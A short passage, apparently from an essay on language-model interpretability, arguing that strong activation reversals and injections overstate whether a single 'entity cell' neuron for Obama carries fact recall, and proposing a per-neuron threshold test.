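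Reversing the same layer strongly enough in an ordinary run would also break recall. The layer would then seem both necessary and sufficient for recall, although it is neither at its normal strength.

This matters for entity cells because Yona and colleagues relied on strong reversals and injections. Their control, a neuron for a different entity, shows that the injected signal is specific to Obama, but not that only one neuron carries it, since other neurons that respond to his name might work equally well at the same strength.

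Researchers could test this by injecting each of those neurons separately and recording the smallest multiple of its normal activation that makes the model recall facts about Obama. A neuron that triggers recall at its normal activation could supply the signal by itself. If several neurons trigger recall only at six times their normal activation, they are more likely to supply the signal together.
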